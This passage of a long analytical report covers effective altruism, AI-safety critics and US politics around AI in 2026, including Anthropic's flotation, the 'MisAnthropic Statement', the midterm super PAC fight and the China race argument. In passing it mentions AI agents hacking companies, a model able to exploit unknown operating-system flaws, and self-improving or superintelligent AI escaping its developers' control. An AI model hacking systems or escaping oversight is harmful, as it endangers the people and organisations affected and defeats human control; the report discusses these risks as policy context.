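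MacAskill concedes two weaknesses in the proposal. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is very likely will want nearly everyone to work on preventing it, because the other problems arise only if humanity keeps control. The new fields also have few organisations so far that could employ people. But these fields would give the movement work that AI companies have little commercial reason to pay for, which would help its independence.

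The movement seems to be recovering. According to figures published with MacAskill's February 2026 interview with Wiblin, donations through effective giving had risen by 40 to 50 per cent in a year, to about $1.8 billion. More than 10,000 people had pledged to give away a tenth of their income, and the community was growing by about 20 per cent a year.

### What the flotation changes

Those donations are small compared with the wealth Anthropic created when it went public on 19 November 2026. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values the promise at $112 billion at the offer price. Spread evenly over 20 years, that would be $5.6 billion a year, about three times what the whole movement now distributes.

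The company and its staff have made other commitments, which UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports from TechCrunch's estimates. Money that once went from effective altruists to AI companies may now go the other way:

| Date | From | To | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Anthropic | $124 million |
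| 2022 | Alameda Research | Anthropic | $500 million |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Effective altruist causes | Over $160 million |
| Promised by 2026 | Anthropic's founders | Charity | $112 billion |
| Promised by 2026 | Anthropic's employees | Charities they choose | About $23 billion |
| Promised by 2026 | Anthropic, to match employees' gifts | The same charities | About $53 billion |
| Promised by 2026 | Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Research, charities or direct payments | About $80 billion |

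Not all of this money will reach effective altruists. The Public Benefit Fund's first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the share price has swung widely. Huxiu's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026) notes that the founders can revoke their promise. But TechCrunch's interviews suggest that much of the employees' giving will go to AI safety research and organisations linked to the movement.

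This can affect a recipient's judgement even if the recipient isn't corrupt. Suppose a charity expects $100 million in Anthropic shares, and a legally binding pause would cut their price by 40 per cent. A successful campaign for the pause would cost the charity $40 million. It might campaign anyway, but its directors would have a financial reason to find the case for a pause unconvincing. The link is explicit for the Public Benefit Fund, whose stake can rise by two percentage points each time Anthropic's value passes certain thresholds, the first at 50 per cent above the offer price. Donors could reduce the problem by selling their shares as soon as they are allowed to and giving cash.

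Anthropic's own staff have more at stake, with an estimated $232 billion in shares between them, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to protect Anthropic's mission, appoints four of the company's seven directors, but all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders can together dissolve the trust. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, told NPR that the founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over safety. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in 2023, but Anthropic's rules provide for it.

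### The charge that the movement is too close

Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published on the day of the flotation, that the movement had grown too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should lead instead. (The same website published Dan Hendrycks's article on utilitarians at AI companies.) The financial argument looks stronger than the philosophical one, because the shares and family ties are a matter of record, while few effective altruists want AIs to take over.

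A day earlier, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety had published the "MisAnthropic Statement", which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself and then racing to build it first. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute among the signatories. Guillaume Verdon, the founder of e/acc, also signed. The signatories disagree widely about AI, and their shared distrust of Anthropic does not imply that they agree on what it should do instead.

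The Center for AI Safety made three specific charges:

- **Self-improvement.** Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape control, but presents it to investors as an advantage. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company* reports that the company's share prospectus described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next.
- **Broken commitments.** In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of risk without the required protections, even if rivals went ahead. It dropped the promise to pause alone in February 2026.
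- **Lobbying.** The centre alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken AI bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight.

The second charge is the most damaging to the idea of influencing AI companies from inside. Huxiu reports that Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, acknowledged pushing for the change, which removed the firmest safety promise the company had made. Open Philanthropy had once put him on OpenAI's board to argue for safety. He may have been right that pausing alone achieves little, as many effective altruists believe. But a promise to stop regardless of rivals is useful only if the company keeps it when rivals are close behind. The statement is not a technical test of Anthropic's models, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) points out, so it doesn't show whether they are more dangerous than other companies' models.

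Ties to AI companies have not stopped everyone from criticizing them. Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first major funding round, also co-founded the institute whose president, Tegmark, signed the statement. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the flotation. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

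### Whether influence from inside works

Defenders of working with AI companies can point to changes in the companies' practices. Within eight months of Anthropic's 2023 policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model after finding that it could discover and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. In June it released a model of the same class for general use, with extra safeguards. Anthropic has also let in independent evaluators and published some of its findings about its models' dangers. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher whom AFP met at an effective altruism conference, said that without the movement's pioneers nobody would take AI safety very seriously today.

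These examples show that AI companies took precautions, but not that effective altruists were responsible. Companies also restrict dangerous products because they fear lawsuits or governments, and a model that can break into operating systems would alarm any sensible executive. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that Anthropic delayed Mythos when it felt it was ahead. The delay therefore hurt its competitive position less than it would have if a rival had been about to release something similar.

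Decisions that hurt a company's business would be better evidence. If safety-minded staff have real influence at Anthropic, it should sometimes hold back a model while a competitor takes its customers, and keep to its new 14-day waiting period when it is behind. It should do this more often than companies with few such staff. Records of internal disputes would also help, since they could show whether executives changed a plan because of safety objections or had already decided to change it. The independent evaluators may be able to see such records, but Anthropic can redact parts of what they publish.

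The movement's independence is easier to check. Once employees are free to sell shares in spring 2027, anyone can see whether organisations that accept Anthropic money become less willing to support binding limits on the company than those that don't. It is more useful to compare each group's positions before and after the gift, because groups that already favour Anthropic may be more likely to seek its money.

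## Critics who reject both camps

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, thinks longtermism and accelerationism are branches of the same dangerous tradition. Other critics say both camps draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, or that neither has any right to decide for everyone else. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think both camps misjudge how technology changes society.

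### The TESCREAL bundle

Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who runs the research institute DAIR, coined the word TESCREAL in 2023. It stands for seven movements. The last two are effective altruism and longtermism, and Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a critical essay, defines the other five roughly like this:

| Movement | What its members believe or do |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance themselves, for example with new senses or indefinitely long lives |
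| Extropianism | People should settle space and create or become many kinds of "posthuman" mind |
| Singularitarianism | People will create a superhuman intelligence fairly soon |
| Cosmism | Nearly the same as extropianism |
| Rationalism | Members of a community that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded try to reason and decide better |

Effective accelerationism has no letter in the acronym TESCREAL, but Torres groups it with the ideologies that do. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and effective accelerationists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Torres writes in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Marc Andreessen described himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while.

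In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres make separate claims about history, eugenics and what drives the race to build AI, each of which needs its own evidence.

The historical claim that these movements share people, ideas and funders is largely right. Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, quotes a *New York Times* profile of Dario Amodei, who in 2007 was telling a friend about *The Singularity Is Near*, by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Effective altruists also helped fund OpenAI and Anthropic. Brennan, who dislikes the TESCREAL label, agrees that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that would surprise most people, such as that human minds are not unique and that intelligences descended from humanity can and should spread across the stars. Brennan compares this to how a medieval peasant would notice how much Republicans and Democrats have in common.

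The two camps still want different laws, as Republicans and Democrats do. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt to AI development, and Andreessen says any slowdown will kill people. Someone who knows only that both are "TESCREALists" can't predict how either would vote on an AI bill. Brennan adds that Torres often writes as if anyone who holds one TESCREAL belief holds them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, so on policy Yudkowsky is much closer to Torres than to Andreessen.

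The label can also lead people to misread arguments. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) treats Andreessen's claim that slowing AI is a form of murder as a longtermist obligation, but the deaths he has in mind, from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire, would mostly be of people alive now or soon. Torres has described longtermism as libertarian transhumanism plus space expansion, on a utilitarian foundation. That fits some longtermists, but AI safety still comes out ahead of bednets in the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's three estimates, in which nobody leaves the Earth. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk, gives a better account, in which longtermism can either restrain the pursuit of advanced AI or make it seem necessary.

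### Eugenics and the race to build AI

Gebru and Torres trace the values behind much of the race to build artificial general intelligence to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. They say that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the early eugenicists remain widespread among people trying to build it. Early eugenicists wanted to improve the population by controlling who had children, and several governments sterilised people they judged unfit. Transhumanism does have a link to eugenics. A guide to the paper published by Globaia points out that the word "transhumanism" dates from 1957, when the biologist Julian Huxley, a prominent member of the British Eugenics Society, adopted it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) adds that the movements rely on early eugenicists' ideas about IQ and promise to liberate a humanity that doesn't really include Black people.

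A link of this kind is weak evidence of what people believe now. Francis Galton and Ronald Fisher, both eugenicists, developed much of modern statistics, which researchers now use to measure racial bias in AI systems. Most transhumanists want people to choose enhancements for themselves, an important difference from compulsory sterilisation, though parents who could afford to select clever children might still produce a very unequal society. Examples of individual bigotry can't show that the old prejudices are unusually common among AI developers. That would require comparing developers with people in similar professions.

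The claim about the race matters most for policy, because if a few ideas caused the race, discrediting them might end it. *Whose Safety?* argues that fear of an apocalypse has made these people want to build AI first, instead of deterring them from building it. This describes the founding of Anthropic fairly well, and Scott Alexander's Plan C even better. But companies with little known connection to the seven movements, including several in China, are also racing. Money and national rivalry would probably keep the race going even if every longtermist resigned. The ideas seem to have done more to start the race than to sustain it. Globaia notes that many people who work on AI don't know about these ideologies, so any influence the ideologies have now must come mainly through founders and funders.

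Gebru and Torres end by recommending that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols, instead of a system meant to do everything. This recommendation doesn't depend on any of this history. Engineers can test a bridge because they know what it will carry, but nobody can list everything a general-purpose AI might do, so nobody can test it in the same way. Vitalik Buterin prefers AI tools to independent agents for a similar reason, although he accepts far more of the transhumanist vision.

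Brennan thinks Torres's own programme demands larger sacrifices than anything longtermists propose. Torres has called for an end to economic growth and for slowing or completely halting technological innovation, though Brennan allows that Torres may have put this more strongly than they meant. For most of history, only about half of children lived to 15. Now 96 per cent do, largely because of growth and technology. A ban on general-purpose AI would not affect vaccines or solar panels, so someone can accept the recommendation about defined tasks without accepting the rest of Torres's programme.

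### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, makes a less personal case. It accepts that future people matter and that AI carries long-term risks, but rejects the way longtermists set priorities.

Loi and colleagues argue that because longtermists multiply even small risks of extinction by a vast number of future people, they cannot treat present harms, including violations of human rights, as comparably important without giving up their method. This goes too far, since some combinations of assumptions favour funding bednets, and Greaves and MacAskill would forbid atrocities regardless of the calculation. But AlgorithmWatch worries more about neglect, and a ban on atrocities would not stop a government preoccupied with superintelligence from ignoring a biased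 welfare algorithm.

Loi and colleagues also think longtermists favour dangers with short, easily modelled causes. AI could instead contribute to a catastrophe by a longer route, in which violations of rights weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can't deal with the next existential threat. They say this is about as plausible as misaligned AI and gets far less attention, though they admit that it would take empirical research to show how common the bias is. (MacAskill's interest in AI-assisted coups is a partial exception.)

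The paper argues that both camps treat superintelligence as inevitable, which leads people to ask how to align it instead of whether to build it. This criticism fits Mechanize's founders but not Yudkowsky. The paper cites him as a pessimistic example, but the article it cites is his call to shut AI development down. The paper's most dated claim is that longtermists concentrate on risks that don't threaten AI companies' business. A legal power to block new models, which even Amodei now supports, could cost those companies a great deal.

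None of this shows that talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument that it does into steps and questions each one. One step is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. But the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of extinction, and more investment need not make anyone forget about bias.

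In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge of distraction in three online experiments in 2024, with 9,300 American and 1,500 British participants. One group read five news items about AI as an existential threat, a second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines and opening lines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the items would differ in content but not in writing quality. All participants then rated various harms.

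Those who read about existential threats became more convinced that AI could cause such a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment. Their views of present harms changed as follows, compared with the control group:

| Question about present harms | Earlier experiment | June 2024 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Can AI cause them? (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| How likely are they within ten years? (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
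| How serious would they be? (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few results were likely to look significant by chance. After they adjusted for this, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant. The fall of 0.42, the only result that fits the distraction charge, narrowly missed significance and did not recur in the larger June experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

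The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make individuals indifferent to bias or lost jobs, at least immediately after a few headlines. They provide less evidence about institutions, because a respondent can rate both dangers as serious, but foundations and parliamentary committees have to divide limited money and time between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of this research, likewise concludes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain an open question. Researchers could measure these effects by checking whether foundations and legislatures that took up existential risk then did less about other harms than similar bodies that didn't.

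Campaigners who fear extinction may do better by talking about harms closer to everyday life. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and can't easily picture themselves in a story about human extinction. The attack on Hugging Face the following year seems to support them. According to ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a discussion among three technology writers, the attack got through to the public after years of talk about extinction had failed to.

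### Who gets to decide

Many critics also object that a small, rich and unrepresentative group is making choices for everybody. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some AI ethics researchers suspect elites worry about extinction because it is the one AI disaster that would also affect them. A faulty facial recognition system, for example, is more likely to send a poor man to jail than a venture capitalist.

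Loi and colleagues also cite, as an example of political influence, a fellowship run by Open Philanthropy that placed Max Katz in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that Open Philanthropy had access to his office, but not that it controlled his positions, since many interest groups help place staff in Congress and he may have held the same views anyway. The objection applies at least as strongly to accelerationists, who rely on venture capital and would leave most decisions about AI to companies.

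Some effective altruists now make the same complaint. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez says the conversation should include everyone, "not just CEOs and a handful of policymakers". She reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, so a more democratic process might well produce the caution that longtermists want. Caution alone wouldn't fully answer the objection, which is also about authority. Häggström's demand for the consent of most of the world's people comes closer to answering it.

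Longtermists can reply that future generations have no vote, and that an electorate of living people will tend to neglect them. This is a fair criticism of democracies, but it doesn't settle who should speak for future generations. Voters can dismiss a senator who misjudges their interests, but trillions of future people can't complain about a company that claims to act for them and misjudges theirs.

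### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with both camps mostly about facts. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they use the title phrase to describe current AI, predict how it will develop in the foreseeable future and recommend how to treat it. They argue that people should not think of AI as a separate species or a potential superintelligence that will act on the world by itself. They don't consider AI trivial, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal.

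The prediction relies on the gap between what a technology can do and what people do with it. Companies have to turn a new ability into products, customers have to reorganise their work, and regulators have to adapt. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan expects this to take decades. Suppose a new drug needs two years of discovery and ten of trials. If AI made discovery ten times faster, patients would get the drug after 10.2 years instead of 12, only 15 per cent sooner. On this view, launching superintelligence sooner would save fewer lives than Bostrom's models imply, and saving the rest would take further work on trials and hospitals.

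Misuse is different, because a criminal can use a new hacking tool without waiting for an organisation to adapt. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that societies should build resilience, the ability to resist attacks and recover from them. They oppose trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands as countries do with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can track enriched uranium, but the techniques for building AI are well known, and rivals match the best systems within months. To stop dangerous AI from spreading, governments would need to license models and restrict those that anyone can download, and would probably demand more power with each advance.

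This is a good argument against relying on secrecy to prevent misuse of existing systems. It is weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, because those runs need huge numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Relying on resilience also means assuming that enough people would survive an attack to recover from it.

The advances of 2026 have made Narayanan and Kapoor more explicit about what would prove them wrong. In his July lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said their framework holds "unless and until" there is a sharp break with the past, such as one caused by AI that improves itself. He took that possibility seriously but said no laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work.

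In November, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleague Rishi Bommasani announced STABL, a research organisation that will measure progress towards self-improving AI. In their first tests, AI agents wrote research papers that expert reviewers clearly rejected. The founders take this as a sign that AI does much better on tasks with checkable answers than on open-ended ones. Their paper *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) criticises both AI executives and the industry's fiercest opponents for assuming that more capable AI will overcome every obstacle to changing society. It also criticises people who defend existing institutions for their own sake, for instance by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

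That may be compatible with METR's finding that AI development at Anthropic has sped up, because METR judged the pace by well-specified tests. Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI has improved rapidly on tasks of that kind. But a company could speed up its research a great deal by automating only the parts that can be checked, such as writing and testing code, so the rejected papers offer limited reassurance.

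Some critics dislike even the word "normal". Watters (2026) rejected it in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a university series on AI in education. Comparing AI with electricity can make its adoption sound inevitable, which is unwelcome to anyone who thinks schools should be free to do without it.

### Common ground on policy

People can doubt that AI will cause human extinction and still want strict rules for AI companies. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* expresses this doubt and suggests that companies preparing to sell shares may be exaggerating their products' power. It still calls for regulation, citing Anthropic's disclosures that Iran had used the company's AI to attack American ships and that China had used it to watch Uyghurs.

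The critics agree with cautious longtermists about some measures but not about others:

| Critics | Agree with many cautious longtermists on | Disagree on |
|---|---|---|
| Torres | A moratorium on advanced AI | Whether a posthuman future among the stars is worth wanting at all |
| Loi and colleagues | Firm safeguards for powerful models | Letting expected value override rights; they want companies and governments to assess effects on rights |
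| Narayanan and Kapoor | Early warning of self-improving AI, and stronger defences | Licensing models, restricting downloadable ones and relying on a slowdown |

Testing before release may be the easiest area for cooperation. Narayanan and Kapoor consider voluntary tests a mild intervention that could give defenders time to prepare. Outside inspectors could check for both bias and hacking in the same visit. Narayanan and Kapoor also have only mild concerns about export controls on chips, though they doubt these would keep dangerous abilities scarce for more than a few months.

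Kapoor and colleagues agree with Lifland on other points but disagree about the research itself. Lifland wants to pause it, partly to gain time for alignment. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing down can provide useful time, but they would use it to strengthen hospitals, courts and computer networks, and they regard alignment as only one defence among many. If agents began to produce open-ended research that their reviewers accepted, Kapoor and colleagues would have to reconsider how much time those institutions have.

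## The conflict in American politics

For years, effective altruists and accelerationists argued mostly with each other, online and at parties in San Francisco. The dispute reached Congress in May 2025, when large technology companies used their influence with the Trump administration to get a clause into a budget bill. The clause would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI rules for ten years. The Republican senator Marsha Blackburn made a deal over it with her colleague Ted Cruz and backed out less than a day later, as Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause. ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli article based on Politico's reporting, treats this as the turning point, because the attempt united consumer groups, antitrust campaigners and worried AI engineers against the industry.

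### Sacks and the investors

The investors and the administration had compatible aims. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz wanted light federal regulation that would override state laws, while President Trump wanted more data centres and a lead over China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI and cryptocurrency, belonged to both groups. He has left that post, but Texas Public Radio reports that his views remain influential in the White House.

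According to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026), Sacks argues that organisations linked to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex", which pushes for regulation that would handicap American companies. Sacks has well-funded allies. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports that executives of his venture firm are among the directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million during the 2026 election cycle, mainly to Republicans, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $50 million, also mostly to Republicans.

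### The campaign groups and the midterms

Some of this money went to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman launched in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The founders copied the cryptocurrency industry, which had spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 to punish politicians who wanted to regulate it and reward those who didn't.

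Brad Carson, a former congressman, set up a rival network, Public First, to campaign for stricter rules. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) adds that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending its money on elections, though Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million.

The two networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written New York's AI safety law. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to oppose him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. He lost to Micah Lasher, but *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) points out that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety.

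The victory also drove away donors to the group. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, the group's only named Democratic funder, said in October that he would not give again.

By the November midterm elections for Congress, both networks had become cautious. Shortly before the vote, Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

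| Group | Main backers | What it wants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans | Light federal rules that override state laws | At least 41 of its 48 candidates won |
| Public First | Anthropic, Amodei, other safety advocates | Binding rules for the most advanced AI | 10 of its 17 candidates won |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make AI industry money a liability for candidates | All 10 candidates they opposed lost |

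Leading the Future had a success rate of 85 per cent, compared with Public First's 59 per cent, but a group can win nearly every race by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that the main cryptocurrency network won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive general-election races it chose. In South Carolina, groups linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline".

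The pro-safety groups' results are not strong evidence of their influence either. Public First's Democratic candidates won and most of its Republican candidates lost, and nearly all the candidates that Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together opposed were Republicans. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, so the results might have been much the same if none of these groups had spent anything.

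Supporters of regulation spent more than opponents. Public First says it spent over $63 million, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Gage counts only the election spending in official filings and finds $44.4 million for all the pro-safety groups and $27.9 million for their opponents. Neither count includes the much larger sums that Andreessen and Horowitz gave to Republicans for reasons that may have had little to do with AI.

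How much AI mattered to voters is unclear. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. But The Blaze's *Don’t be fooled by Bernie Sanders* (2026), an opinion piece, cites a New York Times/Siena survey in which AI and data centres ranked 19th among issues. Both results could be right, since a voter can call several issues major factors and still care most about the economy. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that AI did not decide most people's votes, except in some local contests.

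The clearest results came from local votes on data centres, because the measures dealt with little else. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures, though Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* notes that 21 of the successful ones were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Democrats also ran 659 advertisements that mentioned data centres, after running none between 2020 and 2024. Voters who opposed the industry were mostly worried about noise, electricity and jobs. Their votes helped candidates who want to regulate AI, but few of them voted out of concern for the long-term future.

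### From the Pentagon dispute to the "hoax"

The administration had quarrelled with Anthropic long before the election. In February 2026 the company refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that work without human intervention. Transformer reported that the Defense Department then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work. Anthropic sued in March.

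Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has accused effective altruists of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to "strong arm the United States military into submission", according to *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026). But people can object to mass surveillance without being effective altruists or caring about future generations.

The debate turned to extinction in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Amodei called for slower progress. On 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay, reporters in Ireland asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026).

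The next day Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles and put him on speakerphone. "The robots will not be taking over," Trump said, and he called the whole thing a hoax. International Business Times' *Trump Crashes Jensen Huang's Stage Talk* reports that he also said "we have to be a little bit careful", but added that this was no reason to stop an industry. He wrote on social media that day that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

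The Defense Department joined in by posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. According to Mother Jones, the New York Post and other conservative outlets then attacked effective altruists as woke elitists, including in one story that was mostly about the love life of Nate Soares's partner.

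Effective altruists were an easy target. In a 2024 survey that Forlini cites, 70 per cent of them leaned left, and most were young, white, male and highly educated. Attacking them let officials dismiss the warnings about AI without discussing the evidence. Hinton, Altman and Musk had given similar warnings, but it would have been harder to portray all three as members of a fringe movement.

### The memo and Singer's reply

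Later that month, a memo against effective altruism circulated in the White House. A political adviser to Trump from outside the White House wrote it, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026). The adviser claimed that the movement "built the AI-doom pipeline" and named Dario and Daniela Amodei among the people who built its network. Both deny being effective altruists.

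The memo's main charge was that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The part about foreigners is wrong, since effective altruists usually value a foreigner's life and a compatriot's equally, and send money abroad because it saves more lives there. The part about future people is closer to the truth, but only for strong longtermists. Preventing an AI catastrophe would also protect people alive today.

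Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the movement's founders, answered the campaign in a newspaper column, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*. He says he first took the Defense Department's slogan for satire, and he wonders how an administration that created a Department of Government Efficiency can be against effectiveness. He also cites GiveWell's estimate that donations to the charities it recommends will save more than 340,000 lives.

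Singer's best evidence is a 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, in which 61 per cent would have spent the movement's resources on present suffering and 35 per cent preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He acknowledges that concern about AI has grown a lot since. He has often complained that some effective altruists focus too much on extinction, but he thinks controlling AI is no longer a long-term issue. His main fear is that Trump will turn AI safety into a partisan cause, as he did with climate change, and so make global cooperation impossible.

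The campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini reports a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and says hostility to AI seems to have grown since the attacks began. But people were also reading about AI agents hacking companies, so the attacks may not have caused this growth.

Days after the midterms, Trump told *60 Minutes* that he didn't mind guardrails and was willing to work with Democrats on them, on the condition that they not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China, according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He did not say which rules he would accept. This was a change from September, when he had called himself the only guardrail AI needed, but his reason for resisting regulation was the same.

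### Whether slowing down would hand the lead to China

The China argument has three premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a large and perhaps permanent advantage.
2. If American companies slow down, China will take the lead.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk of going fast.

Many people who fear AI accept the first premise, but it holds only if the winner can control what it has built. A superintelligence that escaped its developers' control would give the United States no advantage over China, and it would be just as dangerous to Americans if an American company had built it.

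Whether the second premise holds depends on the rule. By Amodei's figures, American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Two of the 60- to 90-day waiting periods he proposes would take four to six months, so repeated waits could use up most of the lead if China didn't wait too. A rule that companies must report dangerous incidents would hardly delay them. Opponents of regulation often use the China argument against both kinds of rule, but it is convincing only against waiting periods.

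Trump also told *60 Minutes* that "China has no guardrails", according to Financial Express. That is an exaggeration, because the Communist Party closely supervises algorithms and online content, as ynet notes, while pushing hard to build data centres. Controls on content may do little to prevent a catastrophe, but a government that can impose them could also impose safety rules if it wanted to.

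It is unclear whether the United States wants to agree on AI limits with China. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue in September. On the day of his summit with Xi Jinping, however, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (*Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, Political Wire, 2026). If he was right about China, a slowdown by the United States alone would be riskier. But he could hardly cite China's refusal to accept limits as a reason to move fast when he wasn't asking for any.

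The third premise compares the danger of a Chinese lead with that of an AI catastrophe. Suppose a slowdown would make a Chinese lead 20 percentage points more likely. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be a tenth as bad as an AI catastrophe should accept the slowdown if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.1 × 20, or 2 points. The threshold rises to 10 points for someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be half as bad.

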